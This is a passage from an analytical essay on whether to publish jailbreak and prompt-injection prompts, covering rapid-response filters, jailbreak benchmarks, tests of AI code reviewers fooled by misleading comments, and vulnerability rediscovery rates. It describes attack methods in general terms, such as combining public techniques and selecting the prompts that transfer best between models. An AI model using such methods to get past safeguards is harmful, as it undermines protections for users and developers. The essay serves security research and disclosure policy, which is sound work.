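Miessler answered the first two premises together. He granted that no complete patch exists, but argued that no security is absolute and that defenders who understand an attack can still reduce its effects. He wrote that a reduction of 50 to 90 percent would be significant, though he gave no source for those figures.

*Agentic AI and Security* quotes Schneier as saying of prompt injection, "We simply don't know how to defend against these attacks." But in a more recent test, in July 2026, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts across 72 scenarios against three Claude models working as coding agents, and none succeeded. Willison, who reported the result, wrote that he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem.

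A little arithmetic supports his caution. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent could easily have produced no successes. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, there are really only 72 observations, and the rate could be as high as 4 percent. For an attacker who can keep trying, with independent chances each time, the probability of at least one success is:

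| Success rate per try | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 4% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 0.4 percent | 0.4% | 18% | 87% |

Miessler is right that a tenfold better filter is valuable, since the attacker needs about ten times as many tries, but a patient attacker may still get in, as Cox says. A developer can limit the number of tries by noticing repeated attempts and closing the account, but not when the attacker practises on a downloaded model. A published prompt helps the attacker by making each try more likely to succeed.

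Miessler disputed the third premise, arguing that capable attackers already know how to build systems that combine and vary attack prompts automatically. He based this on his own experience and said that he and many others could produce such a system with a single request to an AI model. Later evidence makes his claim more credible. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios in one test, compared with 13 percent for human researchers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's discoveries to strengthen GPT-5.6. However, a leading laboratory in 2026 could do considerably more than an ordinary criminal could in 2025.

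Other research is closer to what an ordinary attacker could do. Rich Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a study by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Miessler could cite this as proof that attackers need little help, but Cox could reply that the techniques were public, which is what she objected to.

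On the fourth premise, Miessler wrote that he and his friends in the business take care not to release prompts that worked on customers. They may share a technique or a category of attack instead. He is describing people he knows, and nobody seems to have surveyed the industry. The practice also leaves a gap, because a small change to a public prompt that failed against a client could make it succeed.

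Large public collections of attacks do not have to come from clients. Schulhoff writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that his HackAPrompt competition gathered over 600,000 attacks, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have cited the work. The citations show that defenders pay attention to such collections, but not how much their defences improved as a result.

Miessler also compared prompt libraries with Metasploit, a public collection of software exploits that both testers and attackers use. He wrote that people had objected to Metasploit for the same reason, and that the evidence suggested such information helped defenders more than attackers. That evidence was a review by his own AI system, which had more than 64 AI agents argue the two sides. He called its results mixed. A debate between AI agents is no substitute for data on attacks, so the review is weak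 support for his claim.

Collections of adversarial prompts resemble Metasploit in that both let defenders test their systems with the tools attackers use. But an administrator who finds that a Metasploit exploit works can usually install a patch that permanently fixes the flaw, then run the exploit again to confirm that it fails. A company that blocks a published prompt can confirm that this prompt fails, but other prompts may still exploit the same weakness.

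Miessler saw this difficulty and offered what he thought was the best version of Cox's case, which is that adversarial prompts resemble zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet. He accepted that researchers should not release zero-days to the public immediately, but gave three reasons for treating prompts differently: defenders benefit from understanding the attacks, partial defences are worth having, and attackers will soon be able to automate everything. The first two apply equally to zero-days, so they cannot justify a different rule. His argument therefore depends on the third, which is a claim about what attackers could find without help.

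In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) herself published a method for mapping a model's weaknesses that she described as "also an adversarial tool". She said she published it because she had spent more than a year privately warning the heads of AI security companies and they had ignored her. The full-disclosure movement gave much the same reason in the 1990s. Her method takes more work to use than a finished prompt, but by her own account it can map any AI system, so her objection to prompt libraries seems to apply to it too.

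### How quickly developers can block a jailbreak

Google has said that it does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, writing that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

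The idea goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which gave each defence a few successful examples of each of six jailbreaking strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence retrained an input filter on these imitations and harmless prompts. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6 percent and of unseen variants by 93.6 percent. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

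Most of the improvement came from the imitations, which cut the average attack success rate from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent. Cox's third premise therefore applies to defenders as well, because they too can generate variants of a single prompt.

The researchers chose the variants in this experiment in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks to evade it. They also note that rapid response suits cases where each failure does limited harm, since it gives little protection if one harmful answer is enough to cause a catastrophe.

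*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on real prompts from February to December 2023, comprising 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own judgments, with no new human labels, reduced the misses over the whole period from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. The method worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. It could fail against a new kind of attack, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

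Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a public website where users posted universal jailbreaks and voted for those that worked. Cox objects to this sort of library, and this one gave attackers a ranked list. Piet and colleagues also used its archive to build and test their detector, although a developer can collect similar examples privately from its own traffic.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written partly by employees of the Chinese security company Sangfor, has the best evidence from a working product. Sangfor's staff collect at least 30 examples of a new threat from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. AI agents then generate about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process.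 Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

One of the successes shows that detection can improve without causing more false alarms. The original filter blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play prompts. After retraining, it blocked under 2 percent of them and still caught 98 percent of the harmful ones. It also did well on attacks that Ming and colleagues reproduced from published research and had not used in training. However, it handles only single requests and single exchanges, so a jailbreak spread over a long conversation is outside its scope.

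Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether developers can fix known jailbreaks. A developer that has a few examples can often block a known class of jailbreak within a day or so, which is enough to make a report worth receiving. Google's description fits the more ambitious goal of a model that resists jailbreaks nobody has seen yet, and nobody has yet shown that a developer can achieve this quickly. Even a quick fix can begin only after someone recognises the attack, which may take far longer than retraining the filter.

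### Release when the fix is complete, partial or impossible

If a weakness can be fixed completely, the case for publishing is strong once people have had time to install the fix. The details then help administrators check the fix and help other programmers avoid the same mistake. Before a fix exists, publishing them mostly helps attackers, unless the developer will not act without public pressure.

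When the fix is partial, as with most jailbreaks of hosted models, the order of reporting, fixing and publishing matters more. The developer can usually build its filter from a private report, so a later public release is worthwhile only if it helps other defenders. Before releasing exact prompts, the researcher or developer should test the new filter on fresh variants, because if it stops only the reported prompt, attackers can easily alter that prompt to get past it. How reliable the filter must be depends on the possible harm. If a prompt makes a chatbot insult people, publication is reasonable even if the filter misses one variant in a hundred. That miss rate is too high for a prompt that yields instructions for a weapon, and publishing only a description of the class of attack is safer.

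If the weakness can't be fixed, an embargo that lasts until there is a patch will never end. People who rely on the system still need to know that it is unsafe, so that they can keep it away from confidential files or stop using it. A description of the weakness and how often attacks succeed will usually tell them enough, and adding working prompts would do little except give attackers a better starting point. Downloaded models are a partial exception, because someone who can retrain a model to stop refusing gains almost nothing from a jailbreak. But the same prompts may also work on hosted models, so researchers should check this before publishing them.

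## Robustness as a requirement for security tools

Someone who buys a security tool needs to know whether it works against attackers, even if nobody can repair its weaknesses. A spelling checker can assume that nobody is trying to smuggle a misspelling past it. A detector of vulnerable code or harmful requests has no such luxury, because attackers will keep changing their inputs until something gets through. The argument from robustness begins with this difference and ends with the claim that researchers should publish their tests. It has four premises:

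1. A security tool faces people who are trying to defeat it.
2. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not show robustness, which is how well a tool keeps its performance when someone is trying to defeat it.
3. Users and independent researchers must be able to check a tool's robustness.
4. They can check it only if researchers publish the tests.

Hardly anyone disputes that security tools have adversaries, and there is good evidence that robustness needs its own tests. People mostly disagree about whether those tests have to be public. That question is harder to settle because "tests" can mean anything from a description of the method to the exact inputs.

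### Kerckhoffs's principle

Defenders of publication often appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) defines it as the requirement that the security of a cipher system lie only in the choice of its keys, and that everything else "should be considered public knowledge". Kerckhoffs made this one of six requirements for military telegraph ciphers, and Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

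The word "considered" matters because it asks designers only to judge whether the cipher would still be secure if the enemy stole the manual. An army can build a cipher that passes this test and still keep the manual secret. The principle therefore supports the claim that a security tool must withstand well-informed adversaries, but it doesn't oblige anyone to give them information.

Some later versions go further. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, calls it a basic rule of cryptography to use published algorithms. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted in the blog post *Friday Star Wars*, wrote that a design should not be secret. Many reviewers could then examine it, and a "skeptical user" could satisfy himself that it was good enough. This argument for independent checking comes much closer to an argument for publication. But they were writing about the design of a mechanism,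 and publishing that is different from publishing a list of inputs that defeat it.

Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to a detector takes some care, because a detector has nothing quite like a key. The owner of a cipher can change a leaked key in minutes, whereas a detector's blind spots remain until someone retrains it. Petitcolas draws the more general lesson that every secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. A hidden set of test prompts meets this standard fairly well, since the tool's safety does not depend on it and the testers can write a new set if it leaks. A detector that is safe only while attackers are ignorant of its blind spots does not meet the standard, so the principle counts against a developer who relies on that ignorance, but not against testers who keep their prompts private until the test.

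### Accuracy on ordinary code

*SoK* shows how much an accuracy score can hide. It compared six general language models, all from 2025 or earlier, with UniXcoder, a smaller model the researchers had trained specifically to find flaws. Each model first judged ordinary C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable. The researchers then altered the functions in ways that should not have affected the verdict and measured how much accuracy changed.

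The six general models had similar F1 scores on the ordinary functions, between 0.61 and 0.66. On the altered functions, the average relative change in accuracy ranged from about 4 percent for GPT-4o to about 19 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that chose among the models by F1 score would not have known about this difference.

GPT-4o's result also shows that a robustness figure can mislead when read without the accuracy figure. *SoK* attributes much of that result to GPT-4o's low accuracy on some of the unaltered samples, which left little room for its accuracy to fall.

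*SoK* concludes that accuracy and robustness are largely unrelated. Seven models are too few to establish this, because a correlation in a sample that small must exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance. But to justify testing robustness separately, it is enough to show that a tool can score as well as its rivals and be much easier to fool, and the spread among the six general models shows this.

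### Thornton's test of AI code reviewers

Separate testing can also produce reassuring results. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) studied whether misleading comments could make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw. Comments are notes that programmers leave in code for other people. The computer ignores them, so a false comment can mislead a reviewer without changing whether the code is vulnerable.

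Thornton wrote 100 short programs (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java), each with one known flaw, covering 91 kinds. Each program had one version without comments and others with accurate, neutral, misleading or openly adversarial comments. The adversarial comments were false assurances that the code was safe. For the first 30 programs, Thornton added three more elaborate kinds of deception. Five commercial and three open-weight models reviewed the programs, some of them under several sets of instructions, for a total of 9,366 main trials.

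In this paired design, each model reviews the same program with and without the adversarial comments, so the program's difficulty cancels out. Only the programs on which a model changed its verdict provide evidence about the comments' effect. If the comments have no effect, a change is equally likely to be a newly found flaw or a newly missed one. McNemar's exact test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

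DeepSeek Chat had the most lopsided split among the eight models. Its verdict changed on six programs, with one flaw newly missed and five newly found. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 14/64, or about 0.22, which is well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found | p |
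|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.46 |

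No model showed a significant effect, but the test could have missed a meaningful effect in any single model. Thornton treats a fall of five percentage points as the smallest that would matter in practice. If the comments had made a model miss five more flaws out of 100 and find no new ones, p would have been 0.06, which is not significant. The combined results are more reassuring. Across all eight models, 48 flaws were newly missed and 53 newly found, which is about what we would expect if the comments had no effect.

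Thornton tested the elaborate deceptions on only the first 30 of the 100 programs. These happened to include no Java, and the commercial models found 98.0 percent of the flaws in these programs even without comments, against 90.5 percent for the other 70. As a result, the deceptions seemed to improve detection by 2 to 11 points when compared with the results for all 100 programs. Nearly all of that improvement disappeared when the comparison used the same 30 programs, which shows why pairing is worthwhile. Thornton also tried these most sophisticated attacks only on easy flaws, and a model that misses none of 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent.

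The study has other limits, most of which Thornton acknowledges. The programs are synthetic and typically 15 to 60 lines long, whereas real flaws often depend on how code in many files interacts. Every program contains a flaw, so the study could not measure false alarms. Thornton scored the reviews by searching for keywords that name the flaw, which would favour a reviewer that mentions every common flaw each time. Thornton also fixed the comments in advance, and attackers who adapt to a particular tool can do better.

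A further 4,646 trials compared four defences. The best gave the model the findings of a static-analysis tool, a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it, and asked the model to verify them. Detection rose to 96.9 percent, and the models caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed when reading the adversarial comments. The figure overstates how well the method would work in practice, because Thornton had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. In ordinary software, such tools overlook flaws and raise false alarms, so the findings given to the model would often be missing or wrong.

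Deleting all comments before the review, the seemingly obvious defence, did worst, with 93.2 percent. A developer who shipped it on intuition with DeepSeek Chat as the reviewer would have lowered that model's rate from 93 to 89 percent, perhaps because weaker models rely on comments to understand the code.

Robustness also depends heavily on the task and the type of manipulation. Thornton cites an earlier study in which planted comments led models to write vulnerable code about 76 percent of the time, although such comments had little effect on models reviewing code. *SoK* found that altering the code itself misled models considerably. A tool that resists one kind of manipulation may be vulnerable to another, so it makes sense to test each separately.

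Thornton published the categories of comment and an example, but withheld copyable versions of the most powerful templates. This caution is strange, since the attacks had hardly any effect. The templates might work better on other tools or on a tired human reviewer, so publishing them could still give attackers some help. But withholding them is unusually harmful here, because when an attack fails, either the tool was strong or the attack was weak, and readers need to see the attack to judge which.

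### Exact prompts and reproducibility

Chao and colleagues created JailbreakBench partly because researchers could not reproduce much of the earlier work on jailbreaks. Many papers withheld their prompts, relied on closed code or tested hosted models that the companies later changed. If a paper reports that an attack worked 80 percent of the time but keeps the prompts private, a reader can't tell whether the attack was strong, the requests were easy or the judge was lenient. In Chao and colleagues' own tests, a well-known attack did somewhat worse than in earlier reports, which they attributed mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. When the prompts and replies are public, anyone can rescore the replies with another judge.

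Publication also preserves material that would otherwise disappear. Some websites for sharing jailbreaks had gone offline by the time Chao and colleagues built their archive. Within two months of the archive's first release, other researchers, including the Google team behind Gemini 1.5, were using its prompts, its list of requests or its instructions for the judge. This shows that the material was useful for research, but not how much any defence improved.

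Publishing the prompts solves only one of the problems Chao and colleagues complained about. A researcher with the exact prompts and a downloaded model can repeat an experiment closely, but a company may have changed a hosted model since the original experiment. In Chao and colleagues' tests, the most popular template from the JailbreakChat website worked for 90 percent of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and for none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched the template because it was so popular. The template also failed on the open-weight Llama 2, so a patch may not be the whole explanation.

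Another attack in the same tests succeeded against GPT-4 on 78 percent of requests. Anyone who tested GPT-4 with only the famous template would have concluded it was immune to jailbreaks.

Published prompts are excellent for repeating a study's result, which requires the exact inputs. They become less useful for testing whether a tool is robust today as developers get to know them, because that test requires inputs the tool's developer has not yet dealt with.

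Chao and colleagues also defend the release by arguing that search engines already provide most of the information their prompts extract. This is a fair point about the answers to their 100 harmful requests, but it applies less to the prompts, because a prompt that works on a request with a harmless, public answer may also work on one whose answer is hard to find.

### What happens to a public test

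Contamination is the best-known way for a public test to lose its value. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find flaws in large programs. Korda and Evron did not evaluate it on the standard benchmarks because those have been online for years and language models have probably trained on them. They cite an analysis of software-engineering benchmarks in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked samples as on others. Even a model that has never seen the answers may be able to guess them in the Juliet Test Suite, a set of more than 80,000 synthetic programs, because the file names include the type of flaw.

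Korda and Evron instead ran their system on eight widely used open-source projects to look for unreported flaws, which no model can have memorised. But nobody knows how many such flaws a project contains, so this method cannot show what share of them the tool missed. It also makes tools hard to compare, and the flaws it finds are live vulnerabilities, which are risky to publish.

Part of the problem with publishing adversarial prompts is that once developers train models on them, as Chao and colleagues want, the same prompts can no longer reliably measure robustness. Suppose a filter misses 30 percent of all attacks, both in a public set of 200 and in general. After the developer trains it on those 200, it catches every one of them but still misses 25 percent of new attacks. The filter has improved by 5 percentage points, but the public benchmark shows an improvement of 30.

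Developers can also tune a tool to a known test on purpose. JailbreakBench is very open, but its rules forbid people who submit attacks or defences from using its judge, because they might tailor their work to the judge's quirks. The rule depends on trust, since the judge is public.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how exposed benchmarks are to such problems. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions, then scored 26 popular language-model benchmarks on which precautions they take. A failure's risk is its severity, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, "developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times" has a severity of 0.8. Restricting test runs cuts the likelihood by 70 percent, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark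 earns the difference, 0.56 points. The totals, on a scale from 0 to 100, form the BenchRisk metric.

BenchRisk scores benchmarks partly on longevity, which covers the ways a benchmark loses its value over time. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less for longevity, and six of those scored zero. Only two scored above 28. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, scored 75, and the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52. The public version of ARC-AGI scored 9. McGregor and colleagues blame academic incentives for the low scores, because conferences strongly encourage researchers to publish their data so that others can reproduce the results.

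These figures should be discounted somewhat. They are expert estimates, and the method awards longevity points for secrecy, so public benchmarks were bound to score badly. BenchRisk also shares an author with AILuminate, the top-scoring benchmark, and most of the 26 benchmarks have nothing to do with software security. McGregor and colleagues looked for independent support by tracking how quickly models caught up with human performance on seven benchmarks. Scores on the private ARC-AGI test rose slowly until mid-2024, while scores on the others rose faster, but the researchers say the sample is far too small to draw conclusions. Secrecy can keep a test from leaking, but it can't stop models from becoming good enough to pass it, and they have since mastered the original ARC challenge too.

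McGregor and colleagues limit their advice on keeping benchmarks private to those that people use for real decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. They accept that researchers trying to improve models learn more from data they can download. Security benchmarks often have both uses. A researcher wants to see which flaws a scanner missed, while a company choosing a scanner wants a score that the vendor could not inflate by tuning the scanner to the test.

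### Renewable benchmarks

If public tests become less useful over time, one answer is to keep making new ones. *SoK* recommends benchmarks that resist leaks and change along with the models. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) built a system that produces such benchmarks with little human work.

The system starts from 200 harmful requests in an existing benchmark. Publicly available attack programs turn these into a large pool of jailbreak prompts, using four small open-weight models as practice targets. The system keeps the 500 prompts that succeed against the most practice targets. Every model is tested on the same 500 prompts, which makes the comparison fair, and the compute-heavy search for attacks happens only once per edition.

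Across ten models that had played no part in their selection, the prompts succeeded 81.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 18.4 percent for the original requests and 53.1 percent for prompts picked from the pool at random. But if nearly every prompt succeeds against nearly every model, the scores bunch together and the benchmark is worse at distinguishing safer models from weaker ones. A selection rule that spread the prompts more evenly over the requests lowered the success rate to 73.3 percent but separated more pairs of models.

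To be renewable, a benchmark must give similar results after its makers replace the questions. Zhang and colleagues generated a second edition that shared no prompts with the first and used it to rank the same ten models again. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.822, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. The two editions ordered 4 of the 45 pairs of models differently.

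This is a good reply to the complaint that withheld prompts make results impossible to reproduce. Testers could publish last year's edition, along with the method, and score models on a new one. Other researchers could not repeat the latest test with the same prompts, but they could generate their own edition and check whether the models ranked in the same order.

Issuing a new edition only partly solves contamination. None of the ten models had trained on the first edition, so the experiment shows that two editions give similar results when models have trained on neither. It doesn't show that a new edition would expose a developer who had trained on the old one. The same attack programs generated both editions, and the filters that Peng and colleagues trained on imitations of a single jailbreak blocked nearly all further attacks of the same kind. A developer who trained on the first edition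 might therefore do very well on the second. Some of that would be real progress against those kinds of attack, but the score would reveal little about other kinds. The testers would have to keep adding new attack methods, which the system makes fairly easy.

Code that renews a benchmark also produces jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues judged that releasing their code posed no significant ethical risk because every attack program it uses was already public. This overlooks their main finding, that selecting the best prompts raised the success rate from 53.1 to 81.8 percent. They describe this selection step as a simple way to make attacks transfer between models, one that earlier work had neglected. Public programs can therefore be combined into something new. A skilled attacker might well have thought of the same step, so the uplift may be small, but the fact that the programs were public does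 not show that it is zero.

### How much of a test has to be public

The need for robustness is a convincing reason to test security tools adversarially and to have someone other than the developer do it. It is a weaker reason to publish the test inputs, and how much weaker depends on who is checking and what they want to know.

A customer mostly needs a verdict from someone trustworthy. A private set of attacks can provide one if the tester is independent and other experts can audit the tests, for example through gated access, in which only approved people see them. Restaurant inspectors similarly publish their criteria and ratings but don't announce their next visit, and diners can rely on the ratings without inspecting the kitchen. MLCommons takes a similar approach by withholding the details of its jailbreak benchmark.

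Researchers have a stronger claim to the inputs, because they need them to find faults in the test. Outsiders found the wrong labels in vulnerability benchmarks by reading the samples. If the samples had been secret, those errors might still be affecting which scanner ranks highest. This reason for publishing is strongest for old code samples, which are among the least risky things to publish. If a test uses working jailbreaks, publishing a selection of old or failed prompts would let outsiders judge its quality without giving them the whole current set.

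The case for disclosure also depends on whether a paper claims that a tool fails or that it is robust. One working example is enough to prove a failure, and the researcher can show it privately to the developer or a referee. A claim of robustness depends on the strength of every attack that failed, so readers have good reason to ask for all of them. Failed attacks are usually the safest to release, unless they work on another tool.

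Testers can split a set of attacks at random, publishing one half for openness and hiding the other so that its scores stay meaningful. If a filter catches 98 percent of the public attacks and 80 percent of the hidden ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the public half. A small gap is weak evidence of tuning, because with 250 attacks in each half and a true catch rate of 90 percent, a difference of five points could be due to chance.

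## Independent rediscovery by attackers

The argument from rediscovery is that withholding half of a set of attacks protects nobody if attackers are about to find that half themselves. Rediscovery means finding a weakness without a clue from whoever found it first.

The argument can run together three claims. Suppose a researcher notices that the café's ordering program reads past the end of the menu:

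1. Someone else will notice it.
2. An attacker will notice it.
3. An attacker will notice it before the café installs the repaired program.

Secrecy is futile only if the third claim is true. A contributor to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, explained that it matters who finds a flaw second. Another well-meaning researcher would send the developer a duplicate report, but an attacker would use the flaw against people while the developer was still keeping it secret.

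Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, because well-meaning finders file reports that somebody can count.

### Rescorla's doubts and Ozment's reply

The debate over rediscovery rates began when Rescorla asked, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, whether researchers should look for flaws at all.

Suppose a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw. The vendor announces a fix, and attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix, causing damage D. If the researcher keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no damage. If an attacker finds it, a small group exploits it privately, causing damage E. Once the flaw becomes public, D follows as well.

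| | Nobody rediscovers the flaw | An attacker rediscovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the vendor | D | D |
| Keep quiet | 0 | E + D |

Telling the vendor reduces the expected damage only if p(E + D) > D, where p is the probability of rediscovery, E is the damage from private attacks, and D is the damage from public ones. If private and public attacks do equal damage, p has to exceed 50 percent. At p = 12.7 percent, private attacks would have to do almost seven times as much damage as public ones. This condition is hard to meet, even though Rescorla made it easier by assuming that every rediscoverer is an attacker. It is easier to meet for software that updates itself, because fewer machines stay exposed after the announcement and D is smaller.

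To estimate the chance of rediscovery, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 during its life, the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is at most 5 percent. Nobody knows the total number of flaws, but if people are using up a limited stock, new finds should become rarer over time. Rescorla looked for such a decline in four operating systems and in 1,391 flaws found between 1997 and 2002. He found little sign of one, so he treated the stock as practically endless and rediscovery as rare.

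The weak point in this argument is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Even if a program contains a great many flaws, two researchers are still likely to both find the easy ones. Rescorla recognised this, and wrote that if people always found flaws in a fixed order, another researcher would soon find any flaw the first did not disclose. He thought random order was approximately right because researchers examine different parts of a program.

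Ozment replied in 2005 with *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He used more accurately dated flaws from one version of the OpenBSD operating system and found signs that the stock of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, although his later work found a slower decline. He also measured rediscovery directly by counting the flaws that Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited to more than one finder.

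Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) reported 14 apparent rediscoveries, a rate of 7.69 percent, in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 12 percent, and some of the people credited together may have collaborated rather than made independent discoveries. The result is still good evidence that the rate was not negligible.

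### The RAND and Harvard estimates

Two studies in 2017 found very different rediscovery rates. In one, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years and kept secret. They found that, on average, other people made 5.76 percent of these flaws public within a year and under 1 percent within 90 days.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted duplicate reports in *Taking Stock*. They collected 2,679 flaws from four software projects, nearly all of high or critical severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it before it became public.

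| Software | Flaws | Rediscovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Chrome supplies two-thirds of the flaws, so the overall figure mostly reflects one browser.

These are revised figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) announced the first version of *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* in July, with a range of 15 to 20 percent. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records, but Google's automated testing system had filed many of those duplicates itself, and others came from one person reporting a flaw twice. For the October revision, Herr and colleagues checked the labelled duplicates by hand. They still counted flaws found by both Google's testing system and an outsider,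 which is reasonable because an attacker can run similar tools.

The remaining errors go in both directions. Some people inflate the count by reporting a flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, while some projects lower it by not recording second reports. In 2014 two teams found Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records. Counting only severe flaws probably lowers the figures too. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws in its programmes but 28.1 percent of those in the next tier.

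The gap between the two studies is partly due to the different kinds of flaws they examined. Ablon and Bogart thought their collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold for use in attacks. Such flaws may be harder to find than those reported to vendors, which include many easy ones.

The studies also counted rediscovery differently. RAND counted a flaw in its collection as rediscovered only when it became publicly known, whereas Herr and colleagues counted a second private report to the vendor. RAND's figures therefore exclude anyone who found a flaw in the collection and kept it secret. The RAND sample was also small, with accurate dates for only about 127 flaws, and outsiders cannot check it because it remains private.

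The Harvard figures are the better guide for a researcher who has just found a flaw with ordinary tools, while the RAND figure is more relevant to a flaw that took unusual skill to find. Neither study can settle the second claim, because attackers do not report the flaws they find to vendors.

### Clustering and the length of an embargo

Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 percent of Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This clustering greatly affects the risk during an embargo.

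If Android's 21.9 percent is the share of flaws rediscovered within a year, and rediscoveries came at a constant rate, the share after t days would be 1 − (1 − 0.219)^(t/365), or about 2 percent after 30 days. If 60 percent of the year's rediscoveries came in the first month, the share after 30 days would be about 13 percent.

| Time since the first report | Share at a constant rate | Share that Herr and colleagues report |
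|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 5.9% | 20.2% |
| Six months | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| One year | 21.9% | 21.9% |

The 13.9 percent figure is imprecise because Google supplied the Android dates only by month. Herr and Schneier's July article describes the same figure as the share within 60 days. The earliest monthly group contained 5.7 percent of the flaws, so the true 30-day share could be anywhere from 5.7 to 13.9 percent. Even the lower figure is nearly three times what a constant rate would give. Chrome's dates are exact, and its one-month share was 6.9 percent, compared with 0.9 percent at a constant rate.

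Quick fixes could also explain some of the clustering. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so flaws that developers fix quickly are unlikely to produce late duplicates. To account for this, Atefi and colleagues measured the chance of rediscovery on each day after the first report using only flaws that developers had not yet fixed. Their data set was much larger, with 25,358 reports for Chromium, the project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. The chance of rediscovery still fell steeply over the first few days, then levelled off into a long tail. They concluded that there is a limited pool of flaws that people find easily and quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

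In the public versions, bug hunters rediscovered 8.6 percent of Chromium flaws and 9.3 percent of Firefox flaws. In Chromium's development versions the share was 4.3 percent, but developers fixed those flaws in 12 days on average, compared with 81 days in the public versions. A rediscovery rate therefore depends partly on how long flaws stay unfixed.

The first weeks of an embargo therefore matter most. In the Android data, if a developer takes three months to release a fix, nearly all the rediscovery that would happen in a year happens before the release. Shortening an embargo from twelve months to three therefore prevents few rediscoveries, but shortening it from three months to one week could prevent many.

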